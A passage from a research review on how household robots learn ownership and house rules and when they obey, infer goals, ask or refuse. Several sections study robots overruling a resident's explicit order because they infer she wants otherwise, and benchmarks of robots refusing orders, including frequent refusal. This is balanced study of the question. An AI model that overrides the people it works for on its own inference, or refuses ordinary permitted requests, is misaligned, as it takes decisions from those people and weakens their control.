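P(hers | objection) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87.

The robot can also learn from her silence. If she watches the robot move the mug and doesn't object, the chance that the mug is hers falls from 0.3 to 0.08. If there was only an even chance that she noticed, it falls to 0.21, and if she was out of the house, it stays at 0.3.

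The result depends on what else could explain the complaint. If the mug is still full of coffee, she might object with probability 0.4 even if it isn't hers. The same objection then raises the probability that she owns it only to 0.46.

Tan and colleagues' system calculates these likelihoods from the rules it has learned, so a designer doesn't have to estimate them. Suppose its only rule forbids moving anybody's belongings, and it gives Ana and Ben a 0.3 chance each of owning the mug. The chance that at least one of them owns it is 0.51, so after a complaint the probability that Ana owns it rises to 0.3/0.51, or 0.59. If the mug is red and another rule forbids moving red things, that rule already explains the complaint, and her probability stays at 0.3. But if the only rule that could explain the complaint concerns Ana's things, her probability rises to 1. The formula doesn't allow for someone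 who objects out of habit or in a bad mood, whereas the 0.05 in the first calculation does.

If someone complains about an object that seemed to have no owner, the robot may be wrong about the owner or about the rule. The program keeps its rules and revises its guess about the owner unless more than 10% of the instructions it has received conflict with the rules. It also guesses the owners of new objects from their position, colour and when each person last handled them. It doesn't use the owners it infers from complaints to make these guesses, because that would count the same evidence twice.

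### Rules that depend on context

An action can be fine in one situation and forbidden in another, so Vasanth Sarathy, Matthias Scheutz and Bertram Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach each norm to a context. Like Williams and colleagues in their rules for indirect requests, they give each norm an interval instead of a single probability.

A designer can calculate an interval of this kind by counting observations. If *f* observations fit a rule and *a* go against it, the lower end is *f*/(*f* + *a* + 2) and the upper end is (*f* + 2)/(*f* + *a* + 2). With no observations, the interval runs from 0 to 1. The constant 2 sets how quickly the interval narrows as evidence accumulates.

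Suppose the robot has started vacuuming 12 times and the parents have stopped it four times. For the rule "no vacuuming", the interval is 0.29 to 0.43, which gives the robot little guidance. But if the baby was asleep on exactly those four occasions, the interval is 0.67 to 1 for "no vacuuming while the baby sleeps" and 0 to 0.2 for "no vacuuming while the baby is awake". If the robot splits the evidence too finely, though, it may never collect enough observations about a case such as Sunday naps when a grandparent is visiting.

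Rules can also conflict. A family may require clean dishes before bed and forbid noise after 10 p.m., so after a late dinner the robot cannot obey both. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz (2018) handled such conflicts by learning a priority weight for each rule. Suppose the family leaves the dishes until morning on nine late evenings out of ten. If people choose between rules in the roughly consistent way that CLIPS assumes for actions, with β = 1, the noise rule outweighs the dishes rule by ln 9, or about 2.2. The robot cannot tell from this figure how either rule compares with one the family has never had to trade off.

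A rule's importance is separate from the strength of the evidence for it. A robot may be certain that the family uses coasters but have heard only once that nobody should move the insulin in the fridge. If it stored importance and evidence as a single number, it would give the coaster rule priority over the insulin rule.

### Asking about belongings

Complaints teach a robot about ownership only after it has done something wrong. *EgoAsk* presents a system that asks the resident questions instead. She wears smart glasses that share her view with the robot. When she handles a cup, the system looks up household tasks that involve cups, and a language model identifies which personal facts would affect them. For each fact, the model must propose two possible answers and explain how each would change what the robot does. For a cup, the system might ask who owns it, what she drinks from it and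 whether others may use it.

The program drops questions the user has already answered. It scores each remaining question from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness, multiplies the two scores, and asks the question with the highest result. It stores the answer with its restrictions, so "I only use this cup for water" becomes a fact about that user and that one cup.

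Eighteen people taught a robot in a simulated home, tidying five objects in each of three rounds. They decided what to teach it in one round, answered its questions afterwards in another, and answered its questions while tidying in the third. They rated the burden of keeping track of what the robot still needed to know at 4.67 out of 7 when they led the teaching, 2.87 with questions afterwards and 2.72 with questions during the task. Recalling what they had done was more of a burden with questions afterwards (5.33) than during the task (3.56). Questions during the task seemed to interrupt them more, but the evidence is weak, and total workload barely differed. Eleven of the 18 preferred being asked during the task.

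The study measured how participants felt about teaching the robot, so it doesn't show whether the robot would later bring the right cup. The objects didn't belong to the participants, which may have made the questions easier or harder to answer than they would be at home. One participant complained that the robot's reply, "Okay, I've remembered it", didn't make clear what it had remembered. This matters a lot for ownership rules, because a robot that misheard the owner's name would keep treating the real owner as someone else. The program also records the source of each answer, which would let a robot give less weight to what Ben says about Ana's mug.

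### What vision-language models already know

A robot doesn't have to learn every norm from its household, because VLMs pick up many in training. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos filmed by people wearing cameras. The model picks the best next action from five options and then the best justification. Many questions involve conflicting norms. When a hiking partner is stuck in mud, for example, helping conflicts with staying safe, and the right answer is to go to dry ground first.

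The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video it scored 22.1%, slightly worse than always choosing the same option, so the wording provided few clues to the answers. Rezaei and colleagues attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The videos show what people should do, which can differ from what a robot should do.

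*RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes designed for robots. Its 2,035 pictures, most of them synthetic, show places from homes to pharmacies from a robot's point of view. A model has to judge whether a proposed action is proper. At least three people labelled each action, and the majority label counted as correct. The score is macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies proper and improper actions, so a model that called everything proper would get about 39. GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models with 73.9, compared with 89.6 for people.

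GPT-5.5's judgments of politeness and privacy came closest to people's, but its errors included being both too permissive and too strict. It approved of a robot blocking children's hands with its body to keep them away from medicines, though the annotators wanted something gentler. It also disapproved of a robot closing the bedroom door for a man who was changing with it open, though the annotators considered this proper.

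Both benchmarks test the model with direct questions about what is appropriate. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead gives models an ordinary task and tests whether they notice that a norm applies. In each of its 550 simulated scenes, the model can reach its goal either properly or by breaking a norm, for instance by taking somebody's belongings without asking or walking through a private room. Taken together, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts but kept the norm in only 24.7%. They therefore reached the goal while breaking the norm in at least 42.7% of attempts.

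Compliance rose when the prompt named a broad category of norm, and rose further when it stated the rule. The models could often follow the norms but did not apply them unprompted. Zhao and colleagues also found that giving Gemini five general norms retrieved from a database of 150,000 helped less than describing the relevant objects and where they were. So noticing that a towel on a chair is somebody's seems harder for the model than knowing the norm. Fang and colleagues' results suggest the same for the strongest models. Adding documents about social norms raised the weaker model Doubao's score from 60.3 to 69.2 on the synthetic pictures, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 72.

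Builders can apply these findings with current models by adding a program that labels each object with its probable owner before the planner runs. This would supply the kind of scene information that helped Gemini. *AIRIS* (2026) reports that studies generally test recognising norms, planning around them and helping people separately, so nobody yet knows how much such a combination would improve a working robot.

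### When residents disagree

In another Baxter demonstration, a man named Jake told the robot to throw away a block. The robot refused because it believed the block was Xuan's. Jake then claimed the block was his alone, and the robot threw it away. Any resident could get around an ownership rule by making the same claim.

The robot would do better to treat a claim of ownership as evidence. Suppose it thinks there is an 87% chance that a mug is Ana's and a 13% chance that it is Ben's. Ben then says the mug is his. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was his and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the chance that it is his rises to 57%. The remaining 43% chance that it is Ana's is too high for the robot to throw the mug away on Ben's word.

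Shared rooms have no single owner who can settle conflicts over rules. Suppose Ana has banned shoes from the living room, and Ben asks the robot to bring his boots to the sofa. If the robot always follows the latest instruction, Ben's request overrides the ban. If it always follows the strictest rule, any resident can veto what the others do, and Ana could make the kitchen useless to Ben by forbidding things one at a time. Ranking the residents might suit parents with young children, but adult flatmates don't outrank one another.

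A more workable default is to let authority depend on what is being decided about. The owner decides about a mug, the occupant about a bedroom, and the people who share a living room decide about it together. A rule they agree on stays in force until they change it. If the household agreed on the ban, the robot knows how to answer Ben. If Ana announced it alone, the robot knows only that she and Ben disagree.

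Often the robot can satisfy both people. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a resident with a cold has asked for no air conditioning in the living room, and another resident feels hot and asks for it. The robot should explain the conflict and offer to cool the second resident's own room. Their benchmark allows only one appropriate outcome per scene, but a real couple may both insist on staying in the living room. The robot can then tell the second resident who asked for no air conditioning and leave the two of them to discuss it.

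Children can waive some rules but not others. A child can let the robot throw away her drawing (though a parent may want to keep it), but she can't waive the rule that keeps her away from the wine. A single setting for a child's authority would get one of these cases wrong, so the record for each norm needs its own list of people who can waive it.

Guests can't set house rules and often don't know them, but they own the coats and bags they bring. A system that guesses owners from position would probably assign a visitor's scarf left on a chair to whoever usually sits there, so the robot should be less confident about who owns unfamiliar objects when visitors are in the house.

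### Household, culture or pretrained model

The people who live in a home have the best claim to set its rules, since they have to live with them and are entitled to enforce them. "That's Mine!" leaves the rules entirely to them. The robot starts with none, so it makes a series of mistakes early on. A household can also have rules that a robot shouldn't enforce, such as one adult forbidding another to use the phone.

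Norms from the wider culture protect guests and others who have no say in the household, and they cover situations a family has never discussed. But someone has to decide which culture's norms a robot should follow. Fang and colleagues' annotators all had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may reflect these annotators' own boundaries more than general principles.

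A pretrained model is ready on the first day and covers far more situations than anyone could write down. But its norms have no identifiable author, so a resident who disagrees with one can't find out who adopted it or why. A common objection is that every home with the same model would get the same norms.

Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this objection in *RobotEQ 3.0*. They showed ten people 1,800 scenes, each with five socially acceptable robot actions, and asked which actions they preferred. The participants chose 2.24 of the five actions on average and differed substantially in their choices. A model that knew nothing about them had to give everyone the same answer. Adding facts about each person, such as personality and trust in robots, raised the best model's score from 65.6 to 74.8 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues reported whichever set of facts worked best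 for each person and model, which inflates the gain. They had also picked the ten most different people out of twenty, most of them from a Chinese cultural background.

All five actions in each scene were acceptable, so the study shows that people's preferences differ within the same norms, but not how often one home forbids what another allows. Models seem able to adopt a household's rules when someone states them, since nearly all those that followed a stated rule in LUDIUS also followed its reverse. The objection therefore applies mainly to unstated rules.

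A designer can combine the sources by using the pretrained model's judgment as a prior and updating it with the household's behaviour. Suppose the model gives a 0.9 probability that a family forbids feeding the dog at the table, and the robot then sees the family do it five times without complaint. If the model's judgment counts as ten observations, the probability falls to 9/15, or 0.6, and the robot still treats the rule as more likely than not. If it counts as two observations, the probability falls to 0.26. The more weight the designer gives the prior, the longer the robot applies the same default rules in every home.

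How readily a robot learns from a household's habits should depend on the rule. A family is entitled to feed the dog at the table, and the robot should learn this quickly. But it should never learn to leave a child alone with wine, however many evenings pass without incident.

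## Choosing between the literal command, the inferred goal and a question

A resident on her way out tells the robot to throw away the papers on the table. One sheet in the stack is probably waste, but it could be a form she still needs. The robot can throw the sheet away because she said so, keep it because she presumably doesn't want to lose a form, or call her and ask. From what it has learned about her papers and house rules, the robot can at best estimate how likely the sheet is to be waste and identify its owner, so it still has to choose among these options.

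### Why inferring can beat obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this choice as a repeated game. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different action. The person and the robot share the reward *R*(*a*) = θ · φ(*a*), where φ(*a*) lists the features of an action and θ lists how much the person cares about each feature. Only the person knows θ, but each order gives the robot evidence about it.

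The person sometimes gives a poor order. The chance that she orders action *a* is proportional to exp(θ · φ(*a*)/β). As in CLIPS, β sets how consistently she chooses, but here a lower β means more consistent choices.

A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. Milli and colleagues compare the two by the autonomy advantage, Δ, the expected extra reward from using the inferring robot instead of the obedient one.

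The best possible robot provably acts on the posterior mean of θ, because the reward is linear in θ and the expected reward of each action therefore depends only on that mean. In expectation, this robot never does worse than one that always obeys, since the ordered action is always one of its options. The two robots behave identically only if the person never gives a poor order. As orders accumulate, the estimate approaches the true θ, and the best robot eventually follows only the orders that were right.

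Suppose a robot thinks a resident is equally likely to want all her bank letters kept or all of them thrown away, and she gives the wrong order one time in ten. She says "keep it" about three bank letters and "bin it" about a fourth. The odds that she wants bank letters kept are then 9 × 9 × 9 / 9, or 81 to 1. A robot that acts on the inferred preference keeps the fourth letter, while one that follows the literal command throws it away.

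In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot's advantage grew towards its maximum while its obedience fell. The robot eventually helped careless people more than careful ones, but it learned more slowly from careless people because their orders were weaker evidence.

These experiments used formulas to simulate people. Every order also named exactly one action, unlike "clean the table", so the robot never had to work out what the words meant.

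### When the robot's model is wrong

The fourth bank letter might be a duplicate. If the robot's features include a letter's sender but not whether the letter is a copy, the robot will infer, at odds of 81 to 1, that a sensible order was a slip. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot with fewer features than the person cared about. It disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually outperformed a blindly obedient one. A builder who isn't sure whether a feature matters is therefore better off including it.

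The robot can also misjudge how carefully the person gives orders. Suppose it starts out 95% sure that people want bank letters kept, and a new resident's first order is "bin it". If it thinks she gives the wrong order one time in ten, the odds are 19 to 9 that she wants the letter kept, and it overrules her. If it thinks she does so one time in fifty, the odds are 49 to 19 that she wants it binned, and it obeys.

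A cruder method, maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), avoids this problem. It picks the weights that make the orders most probable, without using a prior. A wrong β multiplies all the weights by the same number, so the ranking of actions stays the same and the robot acts as it would with the right β. A robot using MLE also follows a person's first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best one. The theoretically optimal robot might not, since a strong prior can outweigh the order.

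Milli and colleagues use that last property to detect missing features. Suppose the robot's model of papers includes only their age, and the resident tells it to keep the second oldest of three sheets. She would keep the newest if she valued recent papers, or the oldest if she valued old ones. No preference about age explains her order, so either she made a mistake or something else matters, such as a phone number on the back.

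Their robot obeys every order during a trial period. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that order were the only one it had ever received. If the answers nearly always match the orders, it switches to acting on its estimate of what the person wants. Otherwise it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot earned more reward than the plain MLE robot when features were missing and as much when none were. The test would probably miss an omission that seldom matters, though. If all ten orders concern ordinary bank letters, the result is the same whether or not the robot can recognise a duplicate.

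Milli and colleagues conclude that builders should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that robots should err towards obedience until their models of human preferences improve. Any such model is almost certain to be incomplete, and an incomplete model makes the robot disobey while confident that it is right. However, their simulations draw the features and weights from normal distributions, so disastrous orders are rare. In a home, a mistaken order can do serious harm, such as an order to throw away a passport application, so obedience isn't always the cautious default.

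### The case for doing what she says

Someone can accept all these theorems and still want a robot that does what she says, because the theorems measure only reward.

A robot that follows orders is easier to predict. If the resident knows it will throw away everything she tells it to, she can look through the stack first. If it sometimes overrules her, she also has to predict its guesses about what she wants. Bartneck and Mubin report in *Do as I say* that the 23 people in their experiment had more patience with a predictable robot than with an unpredictable one, which is modest evidence that predictability matters to people. But a robot that follows orders is predictable only when the wording makes clear what to do. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, cites a benchmark in which the rate at which software agents acted varied by tens of percentage points between equivalent phrasings of a request.

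A robot that sometimes refuses can be predictable too. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes machines that consider refusing only when a request crosses a preset threshold, for example when it would interrupt another task or the battery is low. A resident could learn these thresholds and so predict when the robot might refuse.

Obedience also makes it clearer who is responsible. If the robot bins a form because its owner told it to, the mistake is largely hers. If it infers that she wants a bare table and bins a form she never mentioned, she loses it through a choice she didn't make. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, and argue that a person should be able to make a machine break a norm, provided she understands that it will do so and accepts liability. The machine therefore has to give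 its reasons for refusing, and she needs a way to override it. But a resident who has forgotten that the form is in the stack hasn't chosen to lose it, and she could fairly blame the maker of a robot that recognised the form and binned it without warning her.

The third reason is authority. A cleaner who throws out a resident's old magazines may be right that the resident will be happier without them, but the resident can still object that the decision was hers because it is her home. The same objection applies to a robot, however good its inferences are.

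Her authority has limits, which Slavkovik and colleagues set out by the reason for a refusal.

| Why the machine refuses | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Something else is more efficient | In an emergency |

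They are less consistent about danger to the user than the table suggests. In one of their examples, the blind owner of a robot guide dog says "go" while a driver is running a red light. They put this among the cases where the person should not be able to override the robot. Mirsky (2025), in *Bad AI, Good AI*, uses the guide robot as a test case to question the common assumption that artificial teammates should be obedient.

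The child's drawing is harder to resolve using the table. Throwing it away on a parent's order would be antisocial or unethical at worst, so the parent could insist by accepting liability, even though only the child can waive the rule against throwing it away.

Much of the argument for and against obedience is about whether the resident or the robot knows more. The resident knows what she wants and many things the robot has never seen, such as the bank's phone call telling her to ignore the letter. The robot may have seen the form that she forgot. A rule for choosing has to work both when the resident knows more and when the robot does.

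### Putting prices on one sheet of paper

One such rule is to pick the action with the lowest expected cost, as CLIPS does. Suppose that binning a needed paper costs 100, leaving waste on the table costs 1, asking a question costs 0.5 and moving the sheet to a tray for the resident to sort later costs 0.2. If *p* is the chance that the sheet is waste, binning it costs 100(1 − *p*) on average and leaving it costs *p*. The costs of asking and of using the tray don't depend on *p*.

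| Chance of waste | Bin | Leave | Ask | Tray | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Leave |
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Tray |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Tray |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Tray |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Bin |

At a 0.95 probability that the sheet is rubbish, binning it has by far the highest expected loss, even though most people would call it rubbish. Binning is better than leaving the sheet only above 0.990, better than asking only above 0.995, and better than putting it in the tray only above 0.998.

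Asking is never the best choice here because the tray always has a lower loss. If the robot had no tray, asking would have the lowest loss between 0.5 and 0.995. The best choice also depends on the number of sheets. Moving thirty supermarket leaflets to the tray has a loss of 6 and leaves the resident with a pile to sort, while one question about all of them still has a loss of 0.5. BALI's rule compares the burden of interrupting with how unsure the robot is, whereas this rule also includes the harm a mistake would do.

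*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a robot that has just failed at a task and can either try the repair it thinks is right or first ask a person, whose answer may be useful, vague or wrong. If asking carries a penalty of 3, a robot that is right 40% of the time expects a total penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. A robot that is right 80% of the time expects 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks, so it should act. The break-even accuracy is 59%. It rises to 82% if the penalty for asking is 1 and falls to 24% if the penalty is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

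The resident's order counts as evidence in this rule. Suppose the 0.95 probability that the sheet is waste is based only on its appearance, and she would be ten times as likely to say "throw away the papers" if it were waste as if she needed it. Her order then raises the odds that it is waste from 19:1 to 190:1, a probability of 0.995. The expected loss from binning it falls to 0.52, which is still higher than the expected loss from using the tray.

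She could fairly object that the robot has ignored her, since the rule gives no weight to her decision. A designer who takes her authority seriously can add a penalty for overruling her, say 2. This raises the penalty for using the tray to 2.2 and for leaving the sheet to 3.0, while binning it stays at 0.52. Asking stays at 0.5 because it leaves the decision with her. Obeying and asking are now the best options and nearly tied. If she looks at the sheet and repeats the order, the chance that she needs it becomes tiny and the robot should bin it.

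### Reversible mistakes

The tray works well because she can take the sheet out again. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that act on computers and through robots, makes the general point that the same degree of uncertainty may be acceptable before a reversible action but not before an irreversible one.

Reversibility comes in degrees. Suppose the robot puts the sheet in a recycling box that the family empties on Fridays. If there is a 90% chance that she notices a mistake in time, and retrieving the sheet counts as a loss of 2, the average loss from a mistake falls from 100 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8. Binning is then better than using the tray when the probability that binning is right exceeds 0.983, instead of 0.998. With a shredder, the loss would be 100 again. A builder can therefore make a robot more useful without improving its judgement, by having it use a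 box that the family empties once a week.

Putting a paper in the tray isn't perfectly reversible either. If the form is due tomorrow and she doesn't look in the tray until Sunday, she might as well have lost it. Suppose 2% of the needed papers put in the tray are found too late. This adds 2(1 − *p*) to the tray's expected loss. When *p* is 0.95, the tray's expected loss is 0.3 and it is still the best choice. When *p* is 0.70, its expected loss is 0.8 and asking has a lower one. The robot should now ask when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.85. A message telling her what is in the tray would lower the 2%.

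### Calibration

All these expected losses depend on *p* being calibrated, meaning that the robot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The rule is very sensitive to calibration errors when *p* is near 1. Suppose the robot states 0.995, but only 90% of sheets with that score are waste. The expected loss from binning one is then 10, not 0.5. A robot without a tray would have judged binning no worse than asking, when the expected loss was actually twenty times as high.

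The threshold for choosing the bin over the tray was 0.998, which allows one mistake in 500 sheets. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is that low, the robot would have to get about 1,500 such sheets right in a row. No family produces that much paper for a test, so the company would have to pool results from many homes, but confidence that is well calibrated in one home may not be in another.

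CATWAY shows how this can go wrong. Derner's program decides whether a robot should execute, question or refuse an instruction. It estimates the probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. One way to get the probabilities is to ask a language model ten times which condition applies and count the votes. Derner tried this with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. Gemma 4 without reasoning gave the same answer all ten times for 98% of the household instructions he used for calibration.

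On a separate household test set, the model voted unanimously for "clear" 199 times and was wrong 38 times, or 19%. On instructions for a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot, it did so 42 times and was never wrong. A program that had learned from household data not to rely on such votes therefore asked about every clear instruction in the new settings, and did worse there than the same model with a plain prompt asking what to do. The reverse mistake would be more dangerous, because a robot that had learned from the factory instructions to rely on unanimous votes would have been wrong about one in five of the household instructions it classified as clear.

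Derner reduced the problem by also having the model rate each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. He combined the ratings with the votes in a statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions. The average penalty per instruction on the household test was 0.28, compared with 0.57 when a prompt told the model the penalties and 0.83 with a plain prompt that simply asked for a decision. The program executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, but it carried out 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

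In the new settings, its advantage over the prompt that listed the costs was significant for only two of the six model configurations. No robot moved in any of these tests, and they used scripted replies instead of a person's answers.

### Where the costs come from

The penalty of 100 for losing a needed paper is made up. With a penalty of 10, binning would be better than using the tray once the probability that the paper is unneeded exceeded 0.98. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.9998, and the robot would hardly ever throw paper away. The designer can therefore get almost any behaviour by choosing the penalty.

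Derner describes his penalties as a statement of preference rather than an estimate. He set them at 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. When he varied the penalty for unsafe execution from 5 to 100, the average penalty in the new settings stayed between 0.050 and 0.091, and his program usually still beat the simple prompts. This suggests that the method works with many sets of penalties, but it can't show which set a household would choose. He leaves it to future work to ask the people who run a real robot for their own penalties.

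Only the ratios matter, so a resident can state her own. A ratio of 100 to 1 means she would rather find 99 stray leaflets on the table than lose one needed paper. She may not be able to give an exact ratio, but she could probably say whether 10 or 1,000 is closer. Her answer might be different soon after losing a form.

Using a single figure also obscures how much papers differ in importance. Suppose 99 out of 100 needed papers are minor ones, such as shopping lists and old recipes, and losing one does 10 units of harm. The remaining paper is a will, and losing it does 9,010. The average is 100. A robot that can tell them apart should throw away a list when it is 98% sure that nobody needs it, but keep a will unless it is almost certain that nobody needs it. A robot that uses the average will be too cautious with lists and not cautious enough with wills.

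The consequences can also fall on different people. If Ben orders the table cleared and the form is Ana's, he gets a clear table and she bears the consequences of the mistake. The rule has to combine the effects on both of them, and the designer has to choose how much weight each person gets. *RobotValues* shows how common such disputes could be. Its household scenes came from a prompt for moments when reasonable observers could disagree about what the robot should do. A program with one fixed set of weights favors one side in each of these disputes.

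Manufacturers have their own stake in the penalties a robot assigns to mistakes. A company that gets angry calls about lost documents, and none about leftover leaflets, may set the penalty for discarding something important so high that its robot never clears a table. Some outcomes also shouldn't be weighed against others. If losing the child's drawing has a finite penalty, enough small conveniences will eventually outweigh it. A norm can rule such actions out before the robot compares penalties.

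### How people rate a robot that says no

People's reactions could help set the penalty a robot assigns to overruling them. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) collected such reactions for their Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark from 54 people, who read ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot a risky order, such as lifting a crate above its rated load. The robot either complied, refused while expressing concern ("I'm worried this is unsafe"), or refused and offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly. Each participant saw one of the three responses, chosen at random, for each scenario.

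On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 for the robot that complied, 6.11 for the one that refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 for the one that offered an alternative. Participants judged the alternative safest and the refusal with concern most empathic.

Every order was clearly dangerous, so the low score for compliance is unsurprising. The sheet of paper case differs because the order is ordinary and the robot only suspects a mistake. The participants were mostly aged 18 to 24 and in Ukraine, and the scenes took place in hospitals, warehouses and other public places or workplaces. The robot never asked a question or refused without softening the refusal in any scenario.

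The benchmark is a simulation in which a robot receives a series of orders, some of them risky, and can comply, refuse in several ways, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of the risky orders, and one that refused when the estimated risk exceeded a fixed level caused harm on 25.8%. A robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, caused harm on 0.5%, but it refused about 19 times per episode, compared with 11 for the fixed-threshold robot.

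In a separate comparison, the trained robot's harm rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0% when it could no longer ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Its F1 score for refusing the right orders, where 1 is best, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. The simulated person's trust also fell slightly, but a formula fitted to the 54 people's ratings generates that trust, so the drop adds no evidence about how people feel.

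Other studies suggest that the wording and form of a refusal matter. Derner cites a 2026 user study by Horter and colleagues, who found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. Moving the sheet to a tray is closer to trying something than leaving it on the table. Zhu and Williams tested requests that broke a norm and were also beyond the robot's abilities, and concluded that robots should consistently mention the norm when they reject a command. If a parent tells the robot to throw away a drawing that is pinned up out of its reach, "I can't reach it" is true, but the parent may respond by handing it the drawing. "It's your daughter's, and I can't reach it" also explains why the robot would refuse even if it could reach the drawing.

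## Helping without being asked

A resident who has to tell her robot to clear the table has already done part of the work by noticing that the table needed clearing. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, cite studies of domestic work that describe the ideal helper as someone who identifies needs and acts without waiting for a request. A robot that helps this way has no instructions to interpret, so it has to infer what people want from what it has watched them do. Its mistakes are also harder to excuse because nobody asked it to act.

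### Three levels of missing information

Patel and Chernova sort robot assistance by whether the robot knows the person's goal and whether it knows how she will go about it.

| Level | Her goal | How she will pursue it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive (L0) | Known | Known | She tells the robot to empty the dishwasher while she is out |
| Collaborative (L1) | Known | Unknown | They lay the table together, and she may start with the plates or the glasses |
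| Unprompted (L2) | Unknown | Unknown | It is 7:50 a.m., nobody has spoken, and the robot could get out the breakfast things |

The scheme treats a goal as either known or unknown. "Clean the table" gives the robot only part of a goal, so instructions like it fall between L1 and L2.

Some earlier L2 programs infer the person's current goal by inverse planning and then help with it. Like CLIPS, they need a list of possible goals, and in a large home they may not identify her goal with enough confidence to act until she has nearly finished. They also ignore habits, so if she always drinks coffee at eight, they can't use that to get it out in time. Other programs learn habits directly. SLaTe-PRO (Patel, Chernova and a colleague, 2023) and STREAK (2025) predict which object a person will move next and where, then move it for her.

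### Measuring help against a day without the robot

Patel and Chernova define a robot's worth by comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it:

worth of the robot = Δ*V* − Δ*C*

Here Δ*V* is the change in the total value of the goals achieved, and Δ*C* is the change in the effort they take. Suppose laying the table for breakfast takes a resident ten trips. If the robot makes six of them, Δ*C* is −6 and its help is worth six trips. If it puts the bowls in the wrong room and she has to fetch them, Δ*C* is positive and she would have been better off without the robot. The robot can also raise Δ*V*, for example by watering plants she would have forgotten.

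In a simulation, unlike in a real home, researchers can see how a person's day would have gone without the robot, because they start from a record of that day.

### Why recorded behaviour flatters a robot

Researchers have usually tested such robots offline, by replaying a recording of someone's day and checking each of the robot's moves against what the person did next. Suppose the recording shows a resident carrying a bowl from the cupboard to the dining table. If the robot predicts that she wants it on the kitchen counter, the replay counts one mistake and continues as if the bowl were still in the cupboard.

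At home, the bowl is now on the counter. She looks for it in the cupboard, then perhaps decides to eat standing up and never lays the table. The robot has to predict her next move in a kitchen unlike any it has learned from, which makes another mistake more likely.

Patel and Chernova model a robot's errors by assuming that each mistake permanently raises the chance of the next one by a fixed amount. If a robot starts out wrong 10% of the time and each mistake adds one percentage point, after an average of about 235 steps it will be wrong every time, while the error rate measured in a replay would stay at 10%. The assumption is pessimistic because a resident who puts everything back at bedtime resets the robot's error rate.

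A robot's correct help can also change what a person does. In one example, a busy person makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns every morning. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she may have time to make a vegetable omelette, but a robot trained on the recorded breakfasts won't be able to predict what to fetch for it.

### The closed-loop test

In closed-loop evaluation, the person reacts to what the robot does. Patel and Chernova built such a test in VirtualHome from several weeks of recorded routines in three simulated households. The robot can only move objects. The simulated resident follows the recording but skips any move the robot has already made.

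When the robot does something other than the resident's next planned move for an object, a language model selects her response based on the day's moves so far and her plans for the next two hours. She can accept the robot's move, undo it, or redirect the object to where she will need it. For comparison, a second, scripted resident never responds to the robot and, at the usual time, collects the object from wherever the robot left it.

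"Net moves saved" is the number of moves the robot spared her minus the number she made to undo its work, as a percentage of the moves she would have made alone. "Disrupted moves" are those she still had to make, but from an unexpected place. The F1 score combines the share of the robot's moves that were useful with the share of her moves that it took over, and 1 is perfect. The oracle is a robot that knows her future moves and makes each one time step early.

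| Method | F1 offline | F1 with responding resident | Net moves saved | Disrupted moves | Net moves saved, scripted resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Plain language model | – | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% |
| GAP (their own method) | – | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% |
| Oracle | – | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% |

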